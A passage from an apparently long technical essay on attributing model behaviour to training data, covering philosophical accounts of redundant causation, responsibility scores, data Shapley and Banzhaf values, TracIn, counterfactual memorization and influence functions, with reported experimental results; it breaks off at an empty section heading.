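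Schaffer defends individualism. He argues that each throw does what we expect of a cause. Knowing about one rock is enough to predict and explain the broken window, and throwing it harder would have broken the window more violently. A complete physical process also runs from each hand to the glass. Collectivists have trouble saying what one rock contributes. If it causes nothing, the pair's power to break the window has no source. If it causes part of the damage, it does so with a blow that could have shattered the window alone, and it seems odd to deny that such a blow was a cause of the shattering. Schaffer admits that people lean towards collectivism when they hear about "one firing squad" and towards individualism when they hear about nine riflemen. He thinks the first description only directs attention to the group, whereas collectivists can't explain why the second favours individualism.

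D. H. Mellor defends collectivism by arguing that a cause must make its effect more probable. With one rock already on its way, the window was certain to break, so the other throw didn't raise the probability. Schaffer replies that a cause can even lower the probability of its effect. Suppose a vandal with a weak arm throws first, which stops a stronger vandal from throwing. The window is now less likely to break, but if it does, the weak vandal's rock has broken it. This is a good objection to Mellor's definition of a cause, but it doesn't make leave-one-out effects more informative about redundant examples, because those effects measure the kind of difference that Mellor requires.

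Schaffer argues that overdetermination is common wherever something ties the causes together. He is answering Jaegwon Kim, who thought it must be rare because two vandals' rocks would hit a window together only by conspiracy or coincidence. When one big rock breaks a window, its two halves arrive together, and each could have broken it alone. Training examples are more like these halves than like the vandals' separate rocks, because websites copy text from one another and many pages report the same events.

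Schaffer's argument about processes applies better to some models than to others. A nearest-neighbour program that breaks ties by taking whichever tied image comes first in the file copies the label of one cat and never uses the other. In a neural network, each copy of the image normally produces its own change in the weights.

### Near-duplicates and larger training sets

Near-duplicates can make a language model more likely to reproduce a text while making each copy's own effect look smaller. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) showed this by training 1,000 copies of the 1.3-billion-parameter language model GPT-Neo on random selections from 1,500 question-and-answer records. Each record had a 50% chance of being included in each selection. Of the records, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 came from 100 questions, each paired with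 its true answer and with four near-copies of that answer, each with one token changed. The researchers measured a record's effect on itself as the average loss on it in models trained without it, minus the average loss on it in models trained with it.

| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the record's own loss | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of generated answer to true answer (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
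| Largest effect of any record, divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Given only the question, the models came much closer to reproducing an answer that had near-duplicates, yet including such a record had only about a third of the effect of including one without them. Strict leave-one-out tests would probably show an even smaller effect, because they would keep all four of a record's near-copies in every training set. In this experiment, all four were missing from one training set in 16 on average, and in those sets no copy could substitute for the record.

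The last row of the table suggests that two records may be near-duplicates if they affect the same target almost equally. Meeus and colleagues tested this on 20,000 CIFAR-10 photos, again with 1,000 models. Among photos with above-median effects on themselves, they picked the one with the lowest ratio between the largest and second-largest effects on its loss. The photo's own effect was 0.6680, and another photo's was 0.6681. The two were near-duplicates, and the photos with the next five lowest ratios were also near-duplicates of their top matches.

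Yu and colleagues varied redundancy by writing between 1 and 50 differently worded documents about each invented fact. They then tested whether methods that estimate effects without retraining ranked a fact's own documents highest. TRAK found about 90% of these documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. The share found by another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Redundancy doesn't fully explain these drops, because ordinary keyword search still did well. With 50 documents per fact, one simple method also rose from 1% to 100% when the researchers measured log-odds and scored only the ten most influential tokens in each document, instead of averaging over all tokens, which had hidden the documents' connection to the fact.

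*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* provides evidence on what happens as training sets grow. Zheng Dai and David Gifford built most of their image generators by training 22 models, each on about half the data, and averaging their outputs. They used each source of data, such as one image or one artist's work, to train a different combination of models. To remove a source, they could switch off its models and generate the picture again from the same random noise. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 models out of 22, so each source could have its own combination.

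Dai and Gifford trained 23 such generators on between 256 and 162,770 images. For each generated picture, they recorded the largest change that any single removal caused. On average, this largest change shrank as training sets grew, even though larger sets usually had more possible removals. Extrapolating to 100 million images gives a change too small to see. In a generator trained on 8,192 handwritten digits, removing a training image that closely resembled the output often made no visible difference.

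Dai and Gifford conclude that large training sets undermine the foundations of leave-one-out analysis. The trend is clear, but its cause is uncertain. Each removal also switched off about half the models, so part of the change was unrelated to the missing source. That part could shrink because models trained on more data agree more with one another. An image's effect can also shrink without any duplicates because each image makes up less of the data, as in the earlier example of the mean. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that they didn't remove several sources together. A picture that survives the removal of any one source might still depend on three particular photos, or it might survive the loss of a third of the data.

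### Dependence under a contingency

Lewis's test can detect a redundant cause if we first imagine away whatever would have replaced it. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, base a definition of causation on this idea. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether someone drops a match, and equations that determine how some variables depend on others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

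- The event and the outcome both occurred.
- Under some contingency, the outcome would not have occurred without the event. With the event in place, the outcome must survive that contingency, even if we reset any steps between event and outcome to their actual values.
- No part of the event is superfluous. Lighting a match and sneezing is not a cause of a fire, because lighting the match is enough.

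In their example, two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. If the second arsonist had not dropped a match, the forest would have burned with the first match but not without it. The first match is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. The same applies to the two cats: with copy B removed, the answer is "cat" with copy A and "dog" without it, so each copy is a cause, as individualism holds.

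The requirement about resetting steps excludes backups that never came into play. If Suzy had not thrown, the shattering would have depended on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, his throw can't shatter it. Likewise, the farther of the cats at 1 and 1.2 is not a cause if one of the variables records which picture's label the program copied, but both cats are causes if the variables record only which pictures are in the training set. Halpern and Pearl accept that the verdict depends on the choice of variables, and think the debate should be about which description of the situation is better. There is no agreed list of variables for a neural network with billions of weights.

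Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, later allowed only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. Under this rule we can't suppose that copy B is absent while testing copy A, so neither copy is a cause by itself. The pair is a cause, and each copy is what Halpern calls part of a cause. This is close to collectivism, although Halpern adds that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes.

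### From contingencies to a degree of responsibility

The degree of responsibility builds on Halpern and Pearl's first definition of causation. It is zero for an event that isn't a cause. For a cause, it is 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the smallest contingency, meaning the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give the example of an election won 11–0. Each voter's responsibility is 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that voter's vote could change the result.

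When an answer depends on k identical training images, k − 1 of them must be removed before removing the last one changes the answer, so each has a responsibility of 1/k. The two cats therefore get 1/2 each. The score also measures robustness, and Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check that no component of a system is indispensable. An answer that depends on three identical images, each with a responsibility of 1/3, stays the same if any two are removed.

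The count depends on which changes are allowed. If voters in the 11–0 election can stay at home but can't switch sides, ten of them must stay at home before the remaining vote decides the result, so each voter's responsibility falls from 1/6 to 1/11. Deleting a training example is like keeping a voter at home, while changing its label is like making the voter switch sides.

Responsibility does not depend on how much the measurement changes, and *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) criticises the definition for also ignoring how many contingencies a cause has. Suppose page A states where Marie Curie was born, and pages B, C and D each contain a clue, which together let a model work out the answer. The model loses the answer only if page A and at least one clue are removed. Page A therefore becomes decisive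 after the removal of any one clue, while a clue becomes decisive only after the removal of page A. All four pages still have a responsibility of 1/2.

### Searching for the smallest set that flips a prediction

Finding the smallest contingency by trial and error is impractical for most training sets. Even 6,920 examples form almost 24 million pairs, and each pair would need its own training run. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, therefore use estimates to search for a small set of training texts whose removal would flip a classifier's prediction. If the smallest such set has k members, each of them has a responsibility of 1/k. Hu and colleagues study the reverse problem of finding the set of a fixed size whose removal changes the measurement most.

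Yang and colleagues first use influence functions to estimate how much removing each training text would change the predicted probability. They rank the texts by how far each removal would push the prediction towards the other label, then add up the estimates from the top of the list until the total is large enough to flip the prediction. Next, they estimate the model's weights without the chosen texts, recalculate the effects and look for a smaller set among the same texts. They repeat this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 rounds on average. Finally, they retrain without the set to check whether the prediction flips.

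They tested the search on five tasks with two possible labels each, using logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features of a text. These are the results when the features recorded which words a text contained:

| Task | Training texts | Average set size | Set found | Prediction flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 151 | 78% | 78% |
| Essay grades | 11,678 | 134 | 12% | 11% |
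| Emotions | 9,025 | 345 | 91% | 91% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 415 | 67% | 60% |
| Tweets | 18,000 | 177 | 99% | 91% |

Both percentages are shares of all test texts. The average sizes cover only the cases where the search found a set, so they leave out predictions that may have been harder to flip. When the features came from BERT, a neural language model, more of the sets failed to flip the prediction after retraining. For tweets, the search found a set for 90% of test texts, but retraining flipped the prediction for only 68%.

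Some predictions depended on a single training text. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a review as negative when it praised a film for rising above a plot about sex, drugs and show tunes. Removing one training review, which criticised a different film's mixture of sex, psychology, drugs and philosophy, would have corrected the mistake. Removing small sets of training examples could also overturn some high-confidence predictions, so confidence alone doesn't show how many examples a prediction depends on.

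The search found sets for only 12% of the essays. For the others, the estimates never added up to a large enough change. Deleting every training essay with the predicted grade would still almost certainly flip those predictions, because only essays with the other grade would remain. The sets that the search found may not be the smallest possible, because it doesn't test every alternative.

Adding up estimates for single examples is least reliable when those examples are redundant. A search that used exact leave-one-out effects would fail on the two cats, because both effects are zero. In logistic regression, each copy usually still has some effect of its own, so the search has nonzero effects to add up.

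Yang and colleagues also warn that several different sets may flip the same prediction, and that the result may depend on the seed if training is random. In the Curie example, a search that returned pages A and B would have found a smallest set, but it wouldn't have shown that C and D matter just as much as B. The size of the set shows how fragile the answer is, but which examples end up in it can be partly arbitrary.

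In a follow-up, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) change the labels of training examples instead of removing them. They report that relabelling needs smaller sets, usually less than 2% of the training data. This fits the fact that relabelling an example both removes support for one label and adds support for another. For every movie review, the search found a set that was estimated to flip the prediction, but retraining on the changed labels flipped only 72% or 73% of the predictions, depending on the features.

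### Credit for steps in the actual run

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid comparisons with other training sets altogether. Their method, TracIn, assigns credit according to what happened during the actual training run. In its idealised form, each training step uses one example, and an example's score for a test photo is

score(z) = sum, over the steps that used z, of (test loss before the step − test loss after it)

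A step that raises the test loss counts as negative. Since each step belongs to exactly one example, the examples' scores add up to the total fall in test loss over training.

Suppose a neural network initially gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for a new photo. A training step on copy A raises this to 0.8, and a later step on copy B raises it to 0.9. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.223 and then to 0.105, so TracIn gives A a score of 0.470 and B a score of 0.118. If either copy had been missing, the other would have raised the probability to 0.8. Removing either copy would therefore raise the final loss by 0.118, which is that copy's leave-one-out effect. The TracIn scores add up to 0.588, the whole drop in loss, while the leave-one-out effects add up to 0.236.

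The scores depend on the order of the steps, however. If B had come first, B would have scored 0.470 and A 0.118, although the pictures are identical. The practical version of TracIn largely avoids this by using gradients from a few saved versions of the model and ignoring the order of the examples. Identical copies then get identical scores, but the scores add up only approximately to the total improvement.

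Real training also uses many examples in each step, with no obvious way to divide the change in loss among them. TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, estimates each example's share from gradients. In a test on handwritten digits, the estimated change for a whole step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change. Accurate estimates for whole steps don't guarantee that the method will find the relevant examples, though. In the tests by Yu and colleagues on invented functions, TracIn found fewer than 35% of the relevant documents, however many documents there were for each fact.

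Garima and colleagues consider the leave-one-out comparison inferior when a training set contains copies, because deleting one copy is likely to have no effect even if the copies together matter a great deal. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to find where an answer came from. But a developer who deleted copy A because another method gave it a high score would see little change in the model, since copy B would still produce most of the same effect.

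TracIn can also miss examples that prepare the model for later learning. A model might learn to recognise Polish place names from one page without any change in its loss on a question about Marie Curie. A later page about her birthplace might then lower that loss sharply. TracIn would attribute the whole drop to the later page, even if the loss would not have fallen without the earlier one.

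## Averaging one example's effect over many training sets

A redundant example's responsibility depends only on the smallest contingency that makes it decisive. Another approach averages the example's effect over many alternative training sets, including ones that lack its substitutes.

Chakarov and colleagues took this approach in Psi, a tool for finding mislabelled training examples. They explain it with a US presidential election in which California has 55 electoral votes and Wyoming has 3. If the winner has a large lead, neither state's vote passes Lewis's test. But California's vote would decide the result under many more combinations of the other states' votes, so it seems the more significant cause. One such combination is enough to make a vote a cause under a yes-or-no definition, but counting the combinations measures how much of a cause it is.

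### Necessity and sufficiency

Psi scores each training label by Pearl's probability of sufficiency. For an example with label y and a mistake made by the classifier, this is

PS = P(the mistake appears when the label becomes y | the label is not y and there is no mistake)

Suppose that in the earlier election, which A won by 56 votes to 45, everyone except one of A's supporters decides by tossing a coin. Consider only the outcomes where this supporter votes for B and A loses. In about 15% of them, A would win if the supporter voted for A instead. The vote therefore has a probability of sufficiency of about 0.15, although it made no difference to the actual result.

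Leave-one-out tests measure necessity instead, like the earlier question of whether a wet garden would have stayed dry without the sprinkler. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) defines a test of necessity as one that starts with the cause and effect both present and removes the cause, and a test of sufficiency as one that starts with both absent and adds the cause.

Each of the two identical cats in the nearest-neighbour example has a necessity of 0. Its sufficiency is 1, because adding it makes the classifier answer "cat" whenever it otherwise wouldn't. By contrast, when a model can learn a fact only by combining three clues, each clue is necessary. But if two of the clues are each present half the time, independently of each other, adding the third reveals the fact only a quarter of the time.

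Psi changes labels instead of deleting examples. This suits a search for wrong labels, and with two classes each label has only one alternative. A web page used as a training example has no such obvious replacement.

The score also depends on which alternative labellings one considers likely. Alice's training set has five cars, all labelled as animals. Suppose her classifier mistakes a new car for an animal whenever at least three of the five labels are wrong. If the other four labels are equally likely to be right or wrong, each label has a probability of sufficiency of 6/11, or about 0.55. Psi gives more weight to labellings close to the actual one. If each of the other four labels has a 90% chance of staying wrong, the score rises to 0.93, because when the mistake is avoided, it is then usually by only one label.

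Retraining for every labelling would take too long, so Psi approximates the result from values it records during the original training. Chakarov and colleagues tested it by corrupting 10% of the labels in four data sets. In one, they marked every film review containing a certain word as negative, and in another they marked everyone in one demographic group as having a high income. In the other two, which were sets of artificial points, they corrupted labels at random. The table shows the share of labels flagged by Psi that were wrong.

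| Data | Logistic regression | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 58% | 100% |
| Incomes | 70% | 100% |
| Cleanly separable points | 93% | 38% |
| Concentric points | 11% | 18% |

Picking labels at random would have been right 10% of the time. The corrupted labels had raised logistic regression's error rate on new film reviews from 14% to 24%, and reversing the flagged labels without checking them lowered it to 19%. On the concentric points, the wrong labels had hardly changed the classifier's mistakes, so there was little effect for Psi to trace back to them. Since the baseline was random picking, the results don't show how much better Psi is than changing one label at a time.

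### One formula with adjustable weights

Most later methods add or remove whole examples and average the change in a measurement:

value of z = sum over all S of w(S) × [m(θ(S with z)) − m(θ(S))]

Here S is a subset of the other training examples, and the weights w(S) add up to 1. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on one subset, the actual training set without z, so the average reduces to m(θ(D)) − m(θ(D without z)).

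*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) describes a family of such averages called semivalues, in which a subset's weight depends only on its size. Leave-one-out is one of them. The others can rarely be calculated exactly, because even with 21 examples, there are more than a million subsets of the other 20 to consider for each example. Researchers therefore use a sample of the subsets.

One way to choose the weights is to include each of the other examples independently with probability p. If p is 1, the result is the leave-one-out effect. If p is 1/2, all subsets are equally likely and the result is the Banzhaf value, a measure from game theory. For a yes-or-no behaviour that z can produce but never prevent, the Banzhaf value is closely related to sufficiency. It equals the probability that the behaviour is absent without z, multiplied by the probability that adding z produces it in those cases.

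### Thousands of image classifiers

Using random subsets greatly reduces the amount of training needed, because every model provides evidence about every example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained each model on a random 70% of the training images. To estimate a training image's effect on a test image, they calculated how often models trained with that training image labelled the test image correctly, and subtracted how often models trained without it did.

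Estimating ordinary leave-one-out effects for 50,000 images to within about 0.1 would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, and 2,000 for the much larger ImageNet. By their formula, the typical error is at most about 0.035 with 4,000 runs and 0.05 with 2,000.

They wanted to know why networks memorise odd-looking training images. Their theory is that many kinds of image are rare, so a single training image may be the only one that helps with a particular test image. In ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. These pairs included 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set), of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image.

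Feldman and Zhang also removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs and retrained on the rest. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%, which accounted for nearly all the fall in overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. So the averages over subsets identified images that mattered in the full training set, at least as a group.

An image's average effect can differ from its leave-one-out effect. Suppose two training images would each be enough for the model to recognise a test image. Each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, because the other is still in the training set. But the other is missing from 30% of the subsets, so each has an average effect of about 0.3. With three such images, each has an average effect of 0.09, below the threshold of 0.15. Most influences above 0.4 came from near-duplicates of the test image or from photos taken on the same occasion.

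Training just the last layer of the network on each subset was 720 times faster than training the whole network, but it found only 38 strongly memorised images in CIFAR-100, while full training found 18,099.

### Counterfactual memorization in language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the same method to text. They define the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

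mem(x) = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. Measuring accuracy on another document instead of x gives the influence of x on that document. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. Smaller groups of 96 models gave very similar rankings.

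Unusual text scored highest, including tables, passages in several languages and articles in capital letters. A 1937 news report in capitals scored 0.65. Articles about stock options that followed a fixed template scored about 0.04, because models could learn the template from other copies. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, the correlation between the number of near-duplicates and memorization was −0.39. Very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly.

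Most training documents had almost no influence on any particular document outside the training set. One article raised accuracy on an identical copy by 0.378, while a report of an ice hockey game raised accuracy on a differently worded report of the same game by only 0.067. Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger models would show strong influence between texts with similar meanings but no shared wording, but they didn't test this. They also trained each model for 60 passes through its data, far more than is usual for language models, and found that memorization grew with the number of passes.

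Later work tries to avoid training hundreds of models. *TRAP* (2026) splits the data into two halves and trains one model on each. For any example, the difference between the model that saw it and the model that didn't is an unbiased but noisy estimate of its average effect when training on half the data. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests using the loss on unseen strings that are about equally frequent, instead of training a model without the string. This is easier in the paper's experiments, where the training data come from a known distribution, than for text from the web.

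### Data Shapley and the division of credit

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, asked how to compensate patients whose records train a medical model. Their answer, Data Shapley, uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time in random order and retraining after each. An example's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it is added:

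φ(z) = (1/n) × sum over all S of [V(S with z) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

V is the model's performance, n is the number of examples, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S. Each size therefore has the same total weight, 1/n. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- An example that never changes performance has a value of zero.
- Two examples that always make the same difference have the same value.
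- If performance is the sum of two scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each.
- The values of all the examples add up to the full model's performance, if an untrained model counts as zero. This condition is called efficiency.

Leave-one-out meets the first three conditions and fails only efficiency, although Ghorbani and Zou, who list only those three, say it doesn't meet their conditions. The case for preferring Shapley values on principle therefore depends on whether the values need to add up to the total. They do when dividing a fixed payment, but finding bad data requires only a ranking, as Wang and Jia point out.

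Shapley values also depend on how models behave with very little data. In the earlier example, where the model predicts the mean of 2, 4 and 9 and we measure that prediction, we have to decide what the model predicts when the training set is empty.

| Number | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value if the untrained model predicts 0 | Shapley value if it predicts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 4.67 | 3 |
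| 4 | −0.5 | 0.92 | −0.75 |
| 2 | −1.5 | −0.58 | −2.25 |
| Total | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Whether the value of 4 is positive or negative depends on the untrained model's prediction, which has no effect on the finished model. Diehl and Wilson (2025) make this objection in general terms in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*. Strictly speaking, a machine-learning task specifies only how to train on the full data set, so an analyst has to decide how to handle much smaller sets. Their example is a regression with 100 variables and 1,000 records, which has no unique solution with fewer than 100 records. An analyst could reasonably change the method for such small sets or treat them as worthless. Together, these sets have a tenth of the weight in a Shapley value. Leave-one-out mostly avoids this problem because it removes only one record.

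Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from a sample of random orders and stop adding examples once performance is close to that of the full model. In three tests, Data Shapley found mislabelled examples sooner than leave-one-out did, and in two of them leave-one-out did about as well as inspecting examples at random. Ghorbani and Zou also estimated the value of data from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer. Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value, possibly because patients there with and without a diagnosis were of similar ages, while in the whole data set older people were more likely to be diagnosed.

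A high value doesn't guarantee that an example will be useful alongside others. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, explain that choosing the examples with the highest values can produce a set full of duplicates or drawn from a single class. Each example may be valuable on average but add little once the others are included. They therefore calculate separate values for individual test examples, and give less credit for improving predictions that are already well supported by the chosen examples.

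Randomness in training makes these averages noisy too. When Wang and Jia valued the same 20 photos with five random seeds, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. Banzhaf values weight every subset equally, which helps because noise in a few heavily weighted subsets can't distort the ranking. But a stable ranking isn't necessarily the most useful one. In a test of finding mislabelled examples in 13 data sets, Banzhaf values did best on six and Shapley values on three.

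### How the weights treat copies

Suppose that k identical training examples would each be enough to produce an answer, and that nothing else would produce it. Let the measurement be 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Adding a copy then changes the measurement by 1 if no other copy is present, and by 0 otherwise. If each of the other examples is present with probability p, a copy's average effect is

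(1 − p)^(k−1)

For Shapley values, the copy has to come before all the other copies in a random order, which has probability 1/k. This equals the average of (1 − p)^(k−1) over p from 0 to 1.

| Weights | 2 copies | 3 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out (p = 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% subsets, as in Feldman and Zhang | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.00002 |
| Banzhaf (p = 1/2) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
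| 25% subsets, as in Zhang and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.075 |
| Shapley | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

All the rows describe the same data and model, but the average effect of one of the ten copies ranges from 0 to 0.1. Only the Shapley values add up to 1. A small average effect can therefore mean that an example is irrelevant, or that it has more substitutes than the chosen subsets usually remove.

The weights also affect whether people gain by duplicating their own data. Suppose two people each contribute one copy of the same example, so that each has a share of 0.5 under both Shapley and Banzhaf values. If one of them adds nine more copies, that person's total rises to 10/11, or about 0.91, under Shapley values but falls to about 0.01 under Banzhaf values. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) likewise notes that Banzhaf values can be less affected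 by duplicates. But the other person's Banzhaf share also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.001, even though that person changed nothing.

For k exact copies, each copy's Shapley value equals its degree of responsibility, 1/k. The two measures differ when some examples are decisive more often than others. In the earlier example, page A gives Marie Curie's birthplace, and pages B, C and D contain clues that reveal it only in combination. Each page has a responsibility of 1/2. Page A has a Shapley value of 3/4, because it is decisive unless all three clues come before it, and each clue has a value of 1/12.

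### The learning procedure or the model in hand

Averages over seeds don't explain what an example did in one particular model. This objection applies even more strongly to averages over training sets, because they don't hold the actual training data fixed. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, raise this objection against Data Shapley, and *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* raises it against averages like those of Feldman and Zhang.

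The nearest-neighbour program described earlier copies the label of one of two identical cat pictures and never uses the other. The two pictures have the same Shapley value because adding either one to any subset of the other examples makes the same difference. I think it's reasonable to use these values to pay the people who supplied the pictures equally, but they can't show which picture the program used.

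*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* offers an alternative that needs only one training run. It borrows a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorization = (change on texts after training on them) − (change on held-out texts over the same period)

Suppose the average log-probability of some texts rises from −100 to −92 after the model trains on them, while that of held-out texts rises by 5. The estimated effect of training on the texts is then 8 − 5 = 3. This estimate relies on the assumptions that the average log-probability of both sets would have risen equally if the model hadn't trained on either, and that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

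The researchers applied this to Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and public intermediate versions. They measured the log-probabilities of 14,300 training texts and 2,000 held-out texts at 96 points in training. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effects of many earlier texts were no longer statistically significant, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. Memorisation in the largest model was also predictable from a model with 410 million parameters.

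This method describes an actual model, but it estimates the average effect of all the texts from about 1,000 training steps, roughly a million texts at a time, rather than the effect of a single example. The estimates also cover only how well the model predicts those same texts. For a false answer to a user's question, no texts can play the role of the held-out texts, because every training text may have affected that answer.

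Wang and colleagues value each example separately by applying the Shapley rule to every step of one training run. They consider how the test loss would have changed if a step had used only some of the examples in its batch, and use this to divide the step's actual change in loss among all the examples in the batch. An example's total value is the sum of its shares over the run. The simplest approximation of this value is the idealised TracIn score, which gives a principled reason for the way TracIn divides a step among many examples. On the small language model GPT-2, the approximation was generally within 10% of the actual change in loss at each step.

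In one test, a training text still contributed significantly to the model's performance on a complete rewrite of it. Around 16% of the training data had negative values, and removing that data made training faster and the final model better. But the method starts each step from the weights that the actual run produced, so it doesn't measure how the rest of training would have gone without the example. If two copies appear in different steps, the earlier one can still get most of the credit. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) adds that the method requires knowing the test examples before training begins. A developer who discovers a false answer after release would have to repeat the run or have saved enough of it to reconstruct the steps.

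## Estimating the effect without retraining

Nobody can retrain a large model once for every example in its training set, so researchers usually use the finished model and its gradients to estimate the effect of removing an example. The best-known estimate is the influence function, which treats removal as the end point of gradually reducing the example's weight.

### From a small change in weight to a formula

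Let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average loss over n training examples. Now reduce the weight of one example, z, by a small amount ε. The new best weights, θ(ε), minimise

average loss − ε × L(z, θ)

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. At ε = 0 the training set is complete, and at ε = 1/n the example is gone. The rest of the derivation, which Koh and Liang give for an increase in weight, has three steps:

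1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the gradient of the average loss at θ(ε) must equal ε∇L(z, θ(ε)).
2. Differentiate both sides with respect to ε and set ε to 0. The left side becomes H × dθ/dε. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The right side becomes ∇L(z, θ̂).
3. Multiply both sides by the inverse of H. This gives dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

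This is the rate at which the weights begin to move. If they keep moving at the same rate until ε = 1/n, multiplying by the gradient of the measurement gives the estimated leave-one-out effect:

Inf(z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇m(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient of the loss on z is large if the finished model still fits z badly. The inverse curvature accounts for how much the other examples limit how far the weights move. The weights move easily in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and barely at all where it rises steeply. When Koh and Liang left this factor out for a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a 7, although many of them make it less likely to do so.

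When the model is the mean of 2, 4 and 9, its only weight is its prediction, 5. With squared error, the gradient of the loss on 9 is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8, and the curvature is 2. The formula predicts that removing 9 lowers the mean by (1/3) × 8/2 = 1.33, but the mean actually falls by 2.

The error arises because the estimate assumes a constant slope, while the actual slope rises from 1.33 at full weight to 3 at zero weight. In general, the formula gives (z − mean)/n, and the true effect is (z − mean)/(n − 1). The estimate is two thirds of the true effect for three numbers, 99% for a hundred and 99.9% for a thousand, because removing one number among many hardly changes the total weight.

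The error can still be large for some examples when the training set is large. An extreme outlier can have high leverage even among thousands of points, and the influence function leaves out the correction for leverage.

### Where the formula works and where it fails

A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, far too large to invert directly. Koh and Liang avoid writing the matrix out by computing H⁻¹∇m with an iterative method that needs only products of H with a vector, each of which takes about as much computation as a gradient. They run this slow calculation only once per measurement, then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example.

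Koh and Liang tested the estimates on a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated effects on a misclassified test digit, the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. The derivation applies to this model because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best set of weights, and training can reach it.

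Their neural network, which had 2,616 weights, satisfied neither condition. Training had not reached a minimum after 500,000 steps, and the loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added a constant to the curvature, a step known as damping. For the 100 training images with the largest estimated effects, the correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.86. They measured these effects by removing one image at a time and continuing to train the finished network, which is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

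In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) repeated the comparison with deeper networks. They used the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest estimated effects on it. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects for networks trained with a penalty on large weights.

| Network | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photos |
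|---|---|---|
| Small network, as in Koh and Liang | 0.87 | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

In the small network, the correlation also depended on the images chosen. It ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, and it dropped sharply for training images with less extreme estimates. Approximating the inverse Hessian isn't the only cause of the failures, because the correlation could also be low in a tiny network for classifying iris flowers, where Basu and colleagues could invert the Hessian exactly. There it was 0.97 with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without one.

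For two test images from ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15. But the measured effects were also suspect here. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes on all 1.2 million images, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size from extra training could easily hide the effect of removing one image.

### The proximal Bregman response

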